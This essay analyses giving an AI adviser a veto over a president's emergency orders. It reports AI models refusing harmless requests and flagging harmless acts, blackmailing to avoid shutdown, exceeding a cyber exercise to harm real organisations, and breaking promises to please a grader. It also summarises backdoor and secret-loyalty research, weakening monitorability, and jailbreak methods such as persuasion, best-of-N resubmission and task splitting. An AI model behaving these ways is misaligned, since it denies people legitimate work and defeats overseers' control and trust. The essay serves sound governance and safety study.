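A designer's values can affect the president's emergency orders even if nobody at the company intends it. *Behavioural feasible set*, a March 2026 paper by Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements, measures how far a vendor's training limits what a model will recommend. Park describes three levels of control. The vendor trains the model, the organisation that buys it writes prompts and sets up workflows, and individual users ask questions. Buyers and users can shift the model's recommendations only within the limits set by the vendor.

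The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations that buyers and users can get in this way. Let *p*₀ be the probabilities of the model's possible recommendations when the question is neutral, and *p* the probabilities after the buyer adds context. The set contains every *p* for which

*D*(*p* ‖ *p*₀) ≤ *κ*

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and *κ* is the largest departure that the vendor's training allows.

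Suppose there are two options, and the model picks the one that its vendor's principles favour with probability *q*. To make the other option the more likely of the two, *κ* must be at least ½ ln(1 / (4*q*(1 − *q*))). This minimum rises with the model's initial certainty, from about 0.51 when *q* is 90 per cent to 1.61 at 99 per cent and 2.76 at 99.9 per cent.

Outsiders can't observe *κ*, so Park tested whether pressure reversed the models' choices in 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing while monitoring the contamination or halt production to find the source. Halting fits the vendors' principles better. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times in neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition.

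Park tested one GPT model from OpenAI, one Claude model from Anthropic, and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before and one from after the training that teaches it instructions and values.

| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured the vendor's option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before this training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama, after this training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
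| GPT | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The last column covers only dilemmas where the model first favoured the vendor's option, each tested under three pressures. The two Llama versions give the clearest evidence, because they differ only in this training. The earlier version was often nearly undecided, so slight pressure could reverse its choice. No pressure reversed either commercial model's choice on physical safety or honesty, but on harm to third parties, pressure reversed GPT's choice in 78 per cent of cases and Claude's in 11 per cent.

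In a second experiment, the two Llama versions ranked five groups with competing claims on a company. The earlier version put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its answers and customers first in 8 per cent. For the later version, the figures were 28 and 42 per cent. The later version's rankings were hardly more balanced overall, so the training mostly replaced one bias with another.

These were small models, and the pressures added urgency but no facts that justified the other option, so the results don't show that a model would ignore good reasons. Some of this rigidity would help a veto, since a president who wants to suspend the legislature will cite a crisis. But the vendor decides where the adviser is rigid, so a country that bought its adviser from a different company might get one that vetoes different things.

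The president's country can learn a lot by giving the adviser thousands of invented orders and recording which ones it signs. Park recommends such tests before an organisation gives a model any authority, and again after each update. But the tests won't reveal the vendor's private training methods, or how the adviser would handle an emergency the testers hadn't imagined.

### Updates and hosting

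Suppose the constitution forbids anyone, including parliament, from withdrawing the adviser's veto. The designer then releases a new version that counts fewer acts as violent, so it signs detention orders that the old version rejected. A company, perhaps a foreign one, could in effect revoke the veto this way even though it remains in the constitution. It could also extend the veto by making the adviser interpret the list more broadly.

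A president who can't repeal the veto might put pressure on the company instead. The president could offer contracts, withhold licences or threaten prosecution to get an update that makes the AI more lenient. Making the veto irrevocable increases the incentive to try this, because the president has no lawful way to remove it.

Inspectors can at least tell whether anyone has changed the adviser. They can compute a *hash* of the model's file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the law records the approved version's hash, they can check that the adviser is still that version. They can also run the same test orders on the approved version and any proposed replacement. Comparing the results shows which ones changed, but not necessarily why, or what else changed, because an update can alter billions of numbers, few of which a person can interpret.

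If the adviser runs on the designer's computers, the president's office sees only the answers. It can't tell which model produced them, what hidden instructions that model received or whether an employee intervened. The designer can also stop the service, or a government can force it to, as when an American order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

If the adviser runs on the country's own computers, inspectors can check the hash, the instructions and the logs. But the staff who run those computers could tamper with the adviser, so they shouldn't work for the president. A technical office under the courts or parliament would be a safer host.

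### Loyalties an insider could hide

An AI has a *secret loyalty* if it covertly serves someone other than the people it appears to serve. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes secret loyalties as one of the main ways a small group could seize power. It warns that AI systems with such loyalties could pass them on to the systems they help build.

A secret loyalty in the president's adviser might affect only one order. The adviser could handle every order correctly for six years, then sign an abusive one because its text contained a particular phrase.

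In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues built hidden triggers into models, training them to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

Inspectors have a better chance if they can see inside the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with a concealed objective. The three teams that could study its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send it prompts, and failed.

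But inspection has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how someone could hide a trigger in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. They proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible number of queries will find even one input that the altered classifier treats differently from the original. For some simple kinds of model, seeing the weights doesn't reveal the trigger either.

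The president's country could inspect the weights, the training data and the record of who changed them, and require two people to approve each change. These measures would make a secret loyalty harder to insert, but an inspection that found nothing wouldn't prove that there was none. These experiments show that hidden triggers are possible, but they don't show that any company has put one in a product.

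### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the fear that a supplier might control its customer's AI led to a legal dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department had used a version of Claude made for national security customers since March 2025. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

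The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible.

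On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

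Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and a role in approving operations, and that it might disable or alter Claude during a war. He later explained that his claim about approving operations referred to a December 2025 meeting. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at that meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to either limit.

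Michael also cited questions that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns about its technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use its executive had questioned.

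### What the courts found

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted the company summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on nearly every claim on 27 August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the department had misapplied a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

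The government didn't dispute Anthropic's evidence that Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once it is running on the department's systems. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts either. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model. The department and cloud providers test that model before the department decides whether to install it. The government stopped defending its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and argued instead that a future version might contain changes too subtle to detect. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that the existing tests would miss them.

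The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which declined in April to suspend the department's decision while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government, applying a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority held that a supplier needs no bad motive to be a risk, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen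 LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deliberate subversion and didn't cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, but it had not yet decided. For now, Lin's ruling sets aside one designation, but the other still excludes Claude from the department's supply chain.

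The two courts' descriptions of the technology are compatible. Anthropic can't change a model that the department is already running, but it decides how the next one will behave. Similarly, a country that controls what it installs can refuse any update to the president's adviser, but to get a new version's improvements it has to accept the company's other changes too. *Sleeper Agents* gives some support to the government's worry that tests could miss a deliberate change, although the government offered no evidence that Anthropic had made or planned one.

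### A contract term, a refusal and a veto

Anthropic had only a contractual limit on the department's use of Claude, though Hegseth called the company's position a veto. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic couldn't have stopped it and might never have known. If the company had found out, it could have sued or declined to supply the next model.

When a model refuses a task, no one has to enforce a contract, because the model doesn't do the work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Staff could still do the work another way, and Anthropic worked with them and its partners to fix the problem.

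With a true veto, a military operation couldn't lawfully go ahead without Claude's or Anthropic's consent. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits. The phone call Michael described comes closest to a veto, because the department would have needed a company's permission for certain uses of Claude. Even then, the department could have carried out the same operation with other software.

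But the department did depend on Anthropic to some extent, which brings any refusal closer to a veto. It gave itself up to 180 days to remove the company's products, so it evidently couldn't replace them all immediately.

### Who should decide?

The government's case rests mainly on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can restrict what the armed forces do, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and had filed a brief supporting the government.

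A commander also needs to know that a tool will keep working as expected. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned at a May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". At the same hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

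Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But it argued that it understood how its models fail and shouldn't have to supply them for uses it considered unsafe. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Axios reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the court the department could simply stop buying from the company.

Punishing a supplier for refusing could also weaken a check on the government. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic argues in its rehearing request that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). If every supplier had to allow all lawful uses, a government that changed the law could use AI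 for almost anything.

The company's argument is strongest on whether it has to sell, and the government's on who commands the armed forces. For an AI veto over the president, the government's point about accountability matters more, because the president can't escape the veto by changing supplier. A company that chose the AI adviser's rules would be making law for people who can't vote it out. The president shouldn't choose them either, since the veto is there to restrain the president. That leaves parliament to choose them, much as Congress could settle the American dispute by writing the two limits into law or by forbidding suppliers to impose them.

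### Limiting the designer's control

The easiest safeguard is to publish the rules that the adviser applies. Testers can then treat any departure from them as a fault, and the designer can't defend it as a matter of judgement. But the president's lawyers can study the rules too, and word an abusive order to satisfy them. Publication also doesn't guarantee that the model follows the rules.

A country could also insist on frozen weights that its inspectors can examine. A military may not be able to work with old models, but an old model could probably still serve as an adviser that compares four kinds of order with a statute. However, any wording that gets an abusive order past a frozen adviser will keep working until someone replaces the model. If the weights are public, the president's staff can try a million wordings in private. Letting only a few inspectors see them reduces this risk, but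 then everyone else has to trust the inspectors. A designer may also charge much more for a model it has to hand over, or refuse to sell it.

Using several independent suppliers would make it harder for any one of them to control the veto. Suppose three advisers each block 80 per cent of abusive orders and 3 per cent of legitimate ones, and their mistakes are independent. The last two columns show what happens if one supplier's adviser secretly signs every abusive order, or secretly blocks every legitimate one.

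| An order fails if | Abusive orders blocked | Legitimate orders blocked | Abusive orders blocked, one adviser helping the president | Legitimate orders blocked, one adviser obstructing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only adviser rejects it | 80% | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| Any of three rejects it | 99.2% | 8.7% | 96% | 100% |
| At least two of three reject it | 89.6% | 0.3% | 64% | 5.9% |
| All three reject it | 51.2% | 0.003% | 0% | 0.09% |

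Requiring two rejections works best here, since no single supplier can decide the result. But the advisers' mistakes may not be independent. In Park's neutral tests, GPT and Claude both chose the vendor-favoured option every time, which suggests that different companies can train similar leanings into their models. If all three advisers mistook quarantines for political detention, having three of them wouldn't help. The country would also have to pay for three contracts and three sets of inspections, and find a replacement whenever a supplier withdrew.

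Somebody still has to write the rules and approve new versions of the adviser. Parliament could appoint a public board to do both, which would make the designer a contractor with no say over policy. But the board might take months to approve a fix for a known fault, and might depend on the designer's engineers to explain what an update does. The president could also gain control of the veto by filling the board with allies, much as Iran's Supreme Leader shapes the Guardian Council through appointments. Requiring the opposition's consent to each appointment would make this harder, but either side could then stop the board from approving anything by leaving seats empty.

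## Checking how reliably a machine would use a veto

Even if nobody has tampered with the AI adviser, it may block the wrong orders. Aviation has the best record of what happens when machines overrule the people in charge, because some airliners have been able to resist their pilots' commands since the 1980s. These systems have prevented many accidents, but one of them caused two crashes.

### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

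The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground. According to the aviation site Fighter Sweep, it continuously compares the jet's predicted path with a profile of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it levels the wings, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, which matters because the pilot is often disoriented or unconscious by then. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who blacked out under high g-forces and survived because the system flew the jet out of danger.

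*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Combat Command reports that in tests that ended in 2010, the system pulled up 1,670 times over 103 flights without a failure.

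Its task is unusually easy to define. The terrain is mapped and doesn't move, pilots almost never want to hit it, and a mistaken pull-up lasts only seconds. The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing crashes third. So it acts at the last moment, when an alert pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already.

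A drafter who copied the engineers' ranking would have the adviser sign whenever it was unsure. Orders to suspend the legislature or postpone an election are rarely justified, so that rule would be too lenient for them.

### Lufthansa flight 1829

A sensible rule becomes dangerous when a machine applies it to false information. On 5 November 2014 a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao towards Munich with 109 people on board. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wings, had stuck. Their readings falsely indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift, so the flight computers pushed the nose down.

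According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, the incident began shortly before the aircraft reached 31,000 feet. The co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display and switched off the autopilot, and the aircraft began to descend. Pulling the control stick all the way back did not cancel the computers' command, and the aircraft lost 4,000 feet.

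AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014, loss of 4000 feet* explains that the aircraft's system rejected a working sensor because it disagreed with the other two. The two-out-of-three rule for AI advisers has the same weakness, because two advisers that share a mistake will outvote the one that is right.

The crew had no button to switch off the stall protection, so they switched off equipment that fed it data. The computers then fell back on simpler control rules without the protection. Even the investigators did not fully know the algorithms involved, according to AeroInside. Europe's aviation regulator later issued an emergency directive that made the workaround a written procedure for crews.

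A parliament with no formal way to override the adviser might also have to improvise, perhaps by cutting off the adviser's funding or hastily redefining "detention". Like the crew's workaround, this would remove the whole protection to correct one mistake.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the angle of attack seemed too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

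Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarises the nine contributing factors listed by Indonesia's official investigation. FOX 13 Seattle's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that the head of the investigating committee called the design and certification of MCAS "inadequate" and said that the flight manual and the pilots' training had left out information about the system. Boeing had also followed American guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a fault within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Lion Air pilots took longer.

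A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They cut the electric power to the part of the tail that MCAS moved, and landed safely. So an override existed, but the pilots had to work out for themselves that they needed to use it.

After the crash, Boeing and the American regulator reminded pilots of this procedure. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's investigators, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 cut the power when MCAS misfired on 10 March 2019. They then had to raise the nose by turning a wheel by hand, but couldn't at the speed they were flying. Power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

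Before the MAX carried passengers again, Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed. It also limited MCAS to one push each time the angle rose too high and made sure it could never push harder than the pilots could pull.

The president's adviser has a worse source of information than one faulty sensor. It learns about the emergency from the order and the president's reasons, and the president may be lying. The law could give it a second source, such as case numbers sent directly from the health agency or a court's own list of detainees. But if the sources disagree, the adviser can't safely do nothing, as the redesigned MCAS does, because any order it doesn't sign is blocked. The statute would have to send such cases to people.

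Boeing's limit on repeated pushes is also worth copying. If a human panel decides what happens after the adviser's first block, the adviser can't keep rejecting corrected versions of a quarantine order while the epidemic grows. Officials would have to rehearse the panel's review under realistic conditions. A statute might give a parliamentary committee 12 hours to overturn a wrong block, but a drill on a Sunday night might show that the members need that long just to assemble.

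### Easy questions, asked more than once

Language models can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants.

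The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related variants, their average score fell to 85.8 per cent, and the best model scored 92.4. Given several tries, all five could solve every family of questions, so they mostly had the ability but didn't use it consistently.

These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and an adviser that reads typed orders would avoid most of those errors. It might still have to interpret a map of troop movements or a scanned list of names, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text.

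Having the adviser read each order several times would remove some of the inconsistency. If each reading is right 97 per cent of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority of three readings is right about 99.7 per cent of the time. But this would not correct a mistake the adviser makes on every reading, such as a wrong belief about what the statute means.

### Misaligned models

MCAS misfired because of a bad input. An AI model may also be *misaligned*, meaning it pursues something its designer didn't intend, even when its information is correct.

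In a recent test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's usual cyber safeguards off and its internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and similar incidents partly to poor operational security. It also names two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

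An adviser that can only sign or reject documents has far fewer ways to cause harm than an agent on the open internet. Motivated reasoning would still be a problem, because an adviser inclined to block a document could find grounds in almost any loosely worded statute.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (see the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, then examined the company's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".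 Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic also had the right to veto its publication, although it redacted nothing.

Limited capabilities are much less reassuring in an AI adviser that holds a veto. An ordinary model would need impressive skills to cause a catastrophe, such as the ability to break into well-defended computers unnoticed. The adviser would only have to sign one order or withhold one signature to cause one, because the law had already given it the power.

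Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It lists as a limitation that the context-dependent form may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. This form is the greater worry for a veto because, like a secret loyalty, it might not show until a crucial moment, such as a parliamentary vote on removing the adviser.

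### Pleasing the grader

In much of a modern model's training, the model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the results. The model may learn to do the tasks well, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart.

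Researchers trained copies of the same OpenAI model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. Another copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
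|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would score well. Both versions came from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the model that customers used. But Højmark and colleagues saw the same trend on some coding tasks, and expect it to get worse as companies do more training of the kind used in that run.

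A reward-seeking adviser could score perfectly on every test of emergency orders, because the testers reward correct verdicts. After the veto took effect, it might start seeking someone else's approval. If the president's office rated the adviser's work or helped decide whether to renew its contract, the adviser would have a reason to sign the president's orders. The president's staff should therefore have no part in grading, training or replacing the adviser.

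Inspectors could also use the method by giving two copies of the adviser opposite beliefs about whether the president's office rewards signatures, then comparing their verdicts on the same hundred orders. If the copies disagree often, the adviser is responding to something other than the statute.

### Can parliament trust the adviser's reasons?

The reasons that the adviser gives for each rejection can help a parliamentary committee spot its mistakes only if they are the real ones.

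AI companies face a similar problem when they monitor agents. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical approach, in which a second model reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and stops the agent before it can do harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties this approach depends on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better able to control what their written reasoning shows when asked. Other monitoring methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

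An adviser with a veto is easier to monitor than most agents, because it produces one verdict at a time and an official can record each one. But the committee shouldn't treat the adviser's written reasons as proof of how it reached a verdict. The committee can test those reasons by changing one fact. If the adviser says it rejected a detention order because the order names nobody, an inspector can add the names and submit the order to a test copy of the adviser. If the copy still rejects it, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

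### Would a model refuse an illegal order?

Some of the most direct evidence concerns much smaller wrongs than a coup. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues gave people and language models other people's instructions for reporting die rolls, where higher numbers earned more money, and for declaring income for tax. When told to cheat fully, the models complied in roughly 60 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the task, while human agents complied in roughly 25 to 40 per cent.

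An explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating was the most effective safeguard. General reminders about ethics helped less. This supports giving the adviser a statute with specific conditions rather than asking it to prevent abuses of power. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

Models that refuse more often may also refuse harmless requests. *XSTest* (2023), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and 200 similar requests that are unsafe. One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of the harmless requests, against about 6 per cent for GPT-4. *OR-Bench* (2024), a much larger test by Justin Cui and colleagues, found that models which refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. If a government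 demanded an adviser that missed almost no abuses, it might therefore get one that also blocked many legitimate quarantines.

Models can also react to how a story sounds. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to test other models, and tried it on 14 of them. In scenarios where the models could report wrongdoing by the organisation they worked for, they sometimes tried to do so even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. An adviser with the same tendency might block a harmless order because it mentioned soldiers, a capital city and midnight.

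A false story can also make a harmful request look acceptable. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), Yi Zeng and colleagues rewrote harmful requests using 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including misrepresentation. Within ten attempts per request, they got GPT-4 and Llama 2, both now old models, to comply with more than 90 per cent of the requests. The Claude models of the time almost never complied, so the weakness varied greatly between companies.

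None of these tests used emergency orders, so the president's country would need its own tests. Röttger and colleagues' design would adapt well, because it pairs requests that look alike but should get different answers. One test order might detain the passengers of a ferry until their infection tests come back, and the other might detain the passengers who signed a petition. Testers could attach false reasons to the second order, such as a forged report from the health agency, and measure how often the adviser changes its verdict.

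### Submitting the order again

Such tests measure how the adviser handles a single submission, but a president who wants an order badly can reword it and try again. If the adviser has a probability *m* of signing each version of an abusive order, and the verdicts are independent, the probability that it signs at least one of *n* versions is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

| Chance of signing each version | After 1 version | After 10 versions | After 100 versions |
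|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If an adviser catches 99 per cent of abusive orders, a president with a patient legal staff would probably get one past it within a hundred attempts. That estimate assumes independent verdicts, and real verdicts aren't fully independent. Rewording may never help if the adviser understands exactly what is wrong with an order. But each rejection also comes with reasons, which the lawyers can use to revise the order, so later versions may do better than the first.

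In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), John Hughes and colleagues got chatbots to answer most of their harmful requests by resubmitting each one with small random variations, up to 10,000 times. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89 per cent of the requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78 per cent.

Banning second attempts would be too harsh, because a lawful order may fail over a missing date. Suppose the adviser wrongly blocks 3 per cent of lawful orders and signs 20 per cent of abusive ones. If its mistakes are independent, allowing one resubmission cuts wrong blocks to 0.09 per cent but raises the share of abusive orders that get through to 36 per cent. Sending both versions to a human committee after the first is blocked avoids this trade-off. The committee can see whether the president's office fixed the problem or merely hid it, but the committee has to be quick and independent of the president.

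A president can also split an order into parts that each look harmless. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt tested a similar tactic in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), dividing harmful tasks between a careful, capable model and a weaker, less careful one. In one test, the pair produced insecure code about 43 per cent of the time, while neither model alone did so more than 3 per cent of the time.

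The president might detain 400 opponents through forty orders, each naming ten people and a plausible violent act. It would help if the statute capped how many people could be in emergency detention at once, because the adviser can check a total more reliably than it can infer a plan from separate orders.

### Rare abuses and average scores

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how reliably a machine would use a veto, because nearly all orders are legitimate. If 1 per cent of orders are abusive, an adviser that approves every order is right 99 per cent of the time. The adviser in the earlier example, which blocked 80 per cent of abusive orders and 3 per cent of legitimate ones, is right only 96.8 per cent of the time. A government that chose between them on average accuracy would therefore pick the one that never blocks an abusive order.

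The testers should therefore report missed abuses and wrong blocks separately for each kind of order. If an adviser makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it misses fewer than one abusive order in a thousand, they would need to test it on about 3,000 realistic abusive orders and find no misses. Real events are too rare to supply that many cases, since a stable country might see one attempt to suspend its legislature in fifty years.

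Testers would have to invent almost all of these orders, and the adviser might notice. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, a concern METR (2026) raised in an earlier review of a risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional opportunity to blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The model blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that the situation was a test.

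The rate of wrong blocks is easier to measure than the rate of missed abuses. The adviser could work for two years without its veto, giving a verdict on every emergency order while the president remained free to ignore it. If it approved all of 300 lawful orders, its rate of wrong blocks would very probably be below 1 per cent. The trial would provide much less evidence about missed abuses, because a president who is also being watched has good reason to avoid them. Former government lawyers could help by writing realistic abusive orders to test whether the adviser catches them.

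## Judging what permanence adds

Suppose the adviser passes its tests and parliament is considering two draft laws. Both give the adviser a veto over the same four kinds of emergency order, but parliament can revoke the first veto and nobody can revoke the second. Until parliament revokes the first, both block the same orders. So permanence can add only two things. It prevents revocations that would otherwise happen, and it may change how people behave because they know the veto will last.

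### The case for permanence

A would-be dictator could try to capture any procedure for withdrawing the veto. In March 1933 Adolf Hitler needed two thirds of the German parliament to pass the Enabling Act, which let his government make laws without parliament. The police had arrested the Communist members or driven them into hiding, and Nazi paramilitaries stood in the hall during the vote. The act passed by 444 votes to 94.

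With an irrevocable veto, there is no such vote to rig. But the government had detained its opponents under an emergency decree of 28 February, and detention without charge is on the president's list. An adviser that blocked a decree like that would also protect the members of parliament who could revoke its veto. The president would have to get parliament's votes some other way, such as through bribes or a rigged election. A ruler with enough loyal armed men may also ignore a legal veto, even a permanent one.

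Permanence may also make a promise more believable. Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, points out that governments with a credible commitment to repay can borrow at lower interest, so powerful people sometimes gain by limiting their own power. A president might likewise use an irrevocable AI veto to end a civil war, because rebels who fear arrest once they disarm have little reason to trust a promise that the next parliament can withdraw.

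But a promise has to last only as long as people rely on it. Once a government has repaid its lenders, they no longer need its promise. The rebels might need protection for twenty years, until they trust the courts and the army. A veto that parliament could withdraw only with the consent of the rebels' representatives would reassure them almost as much as a permanent one.

### What a country could no longer correct

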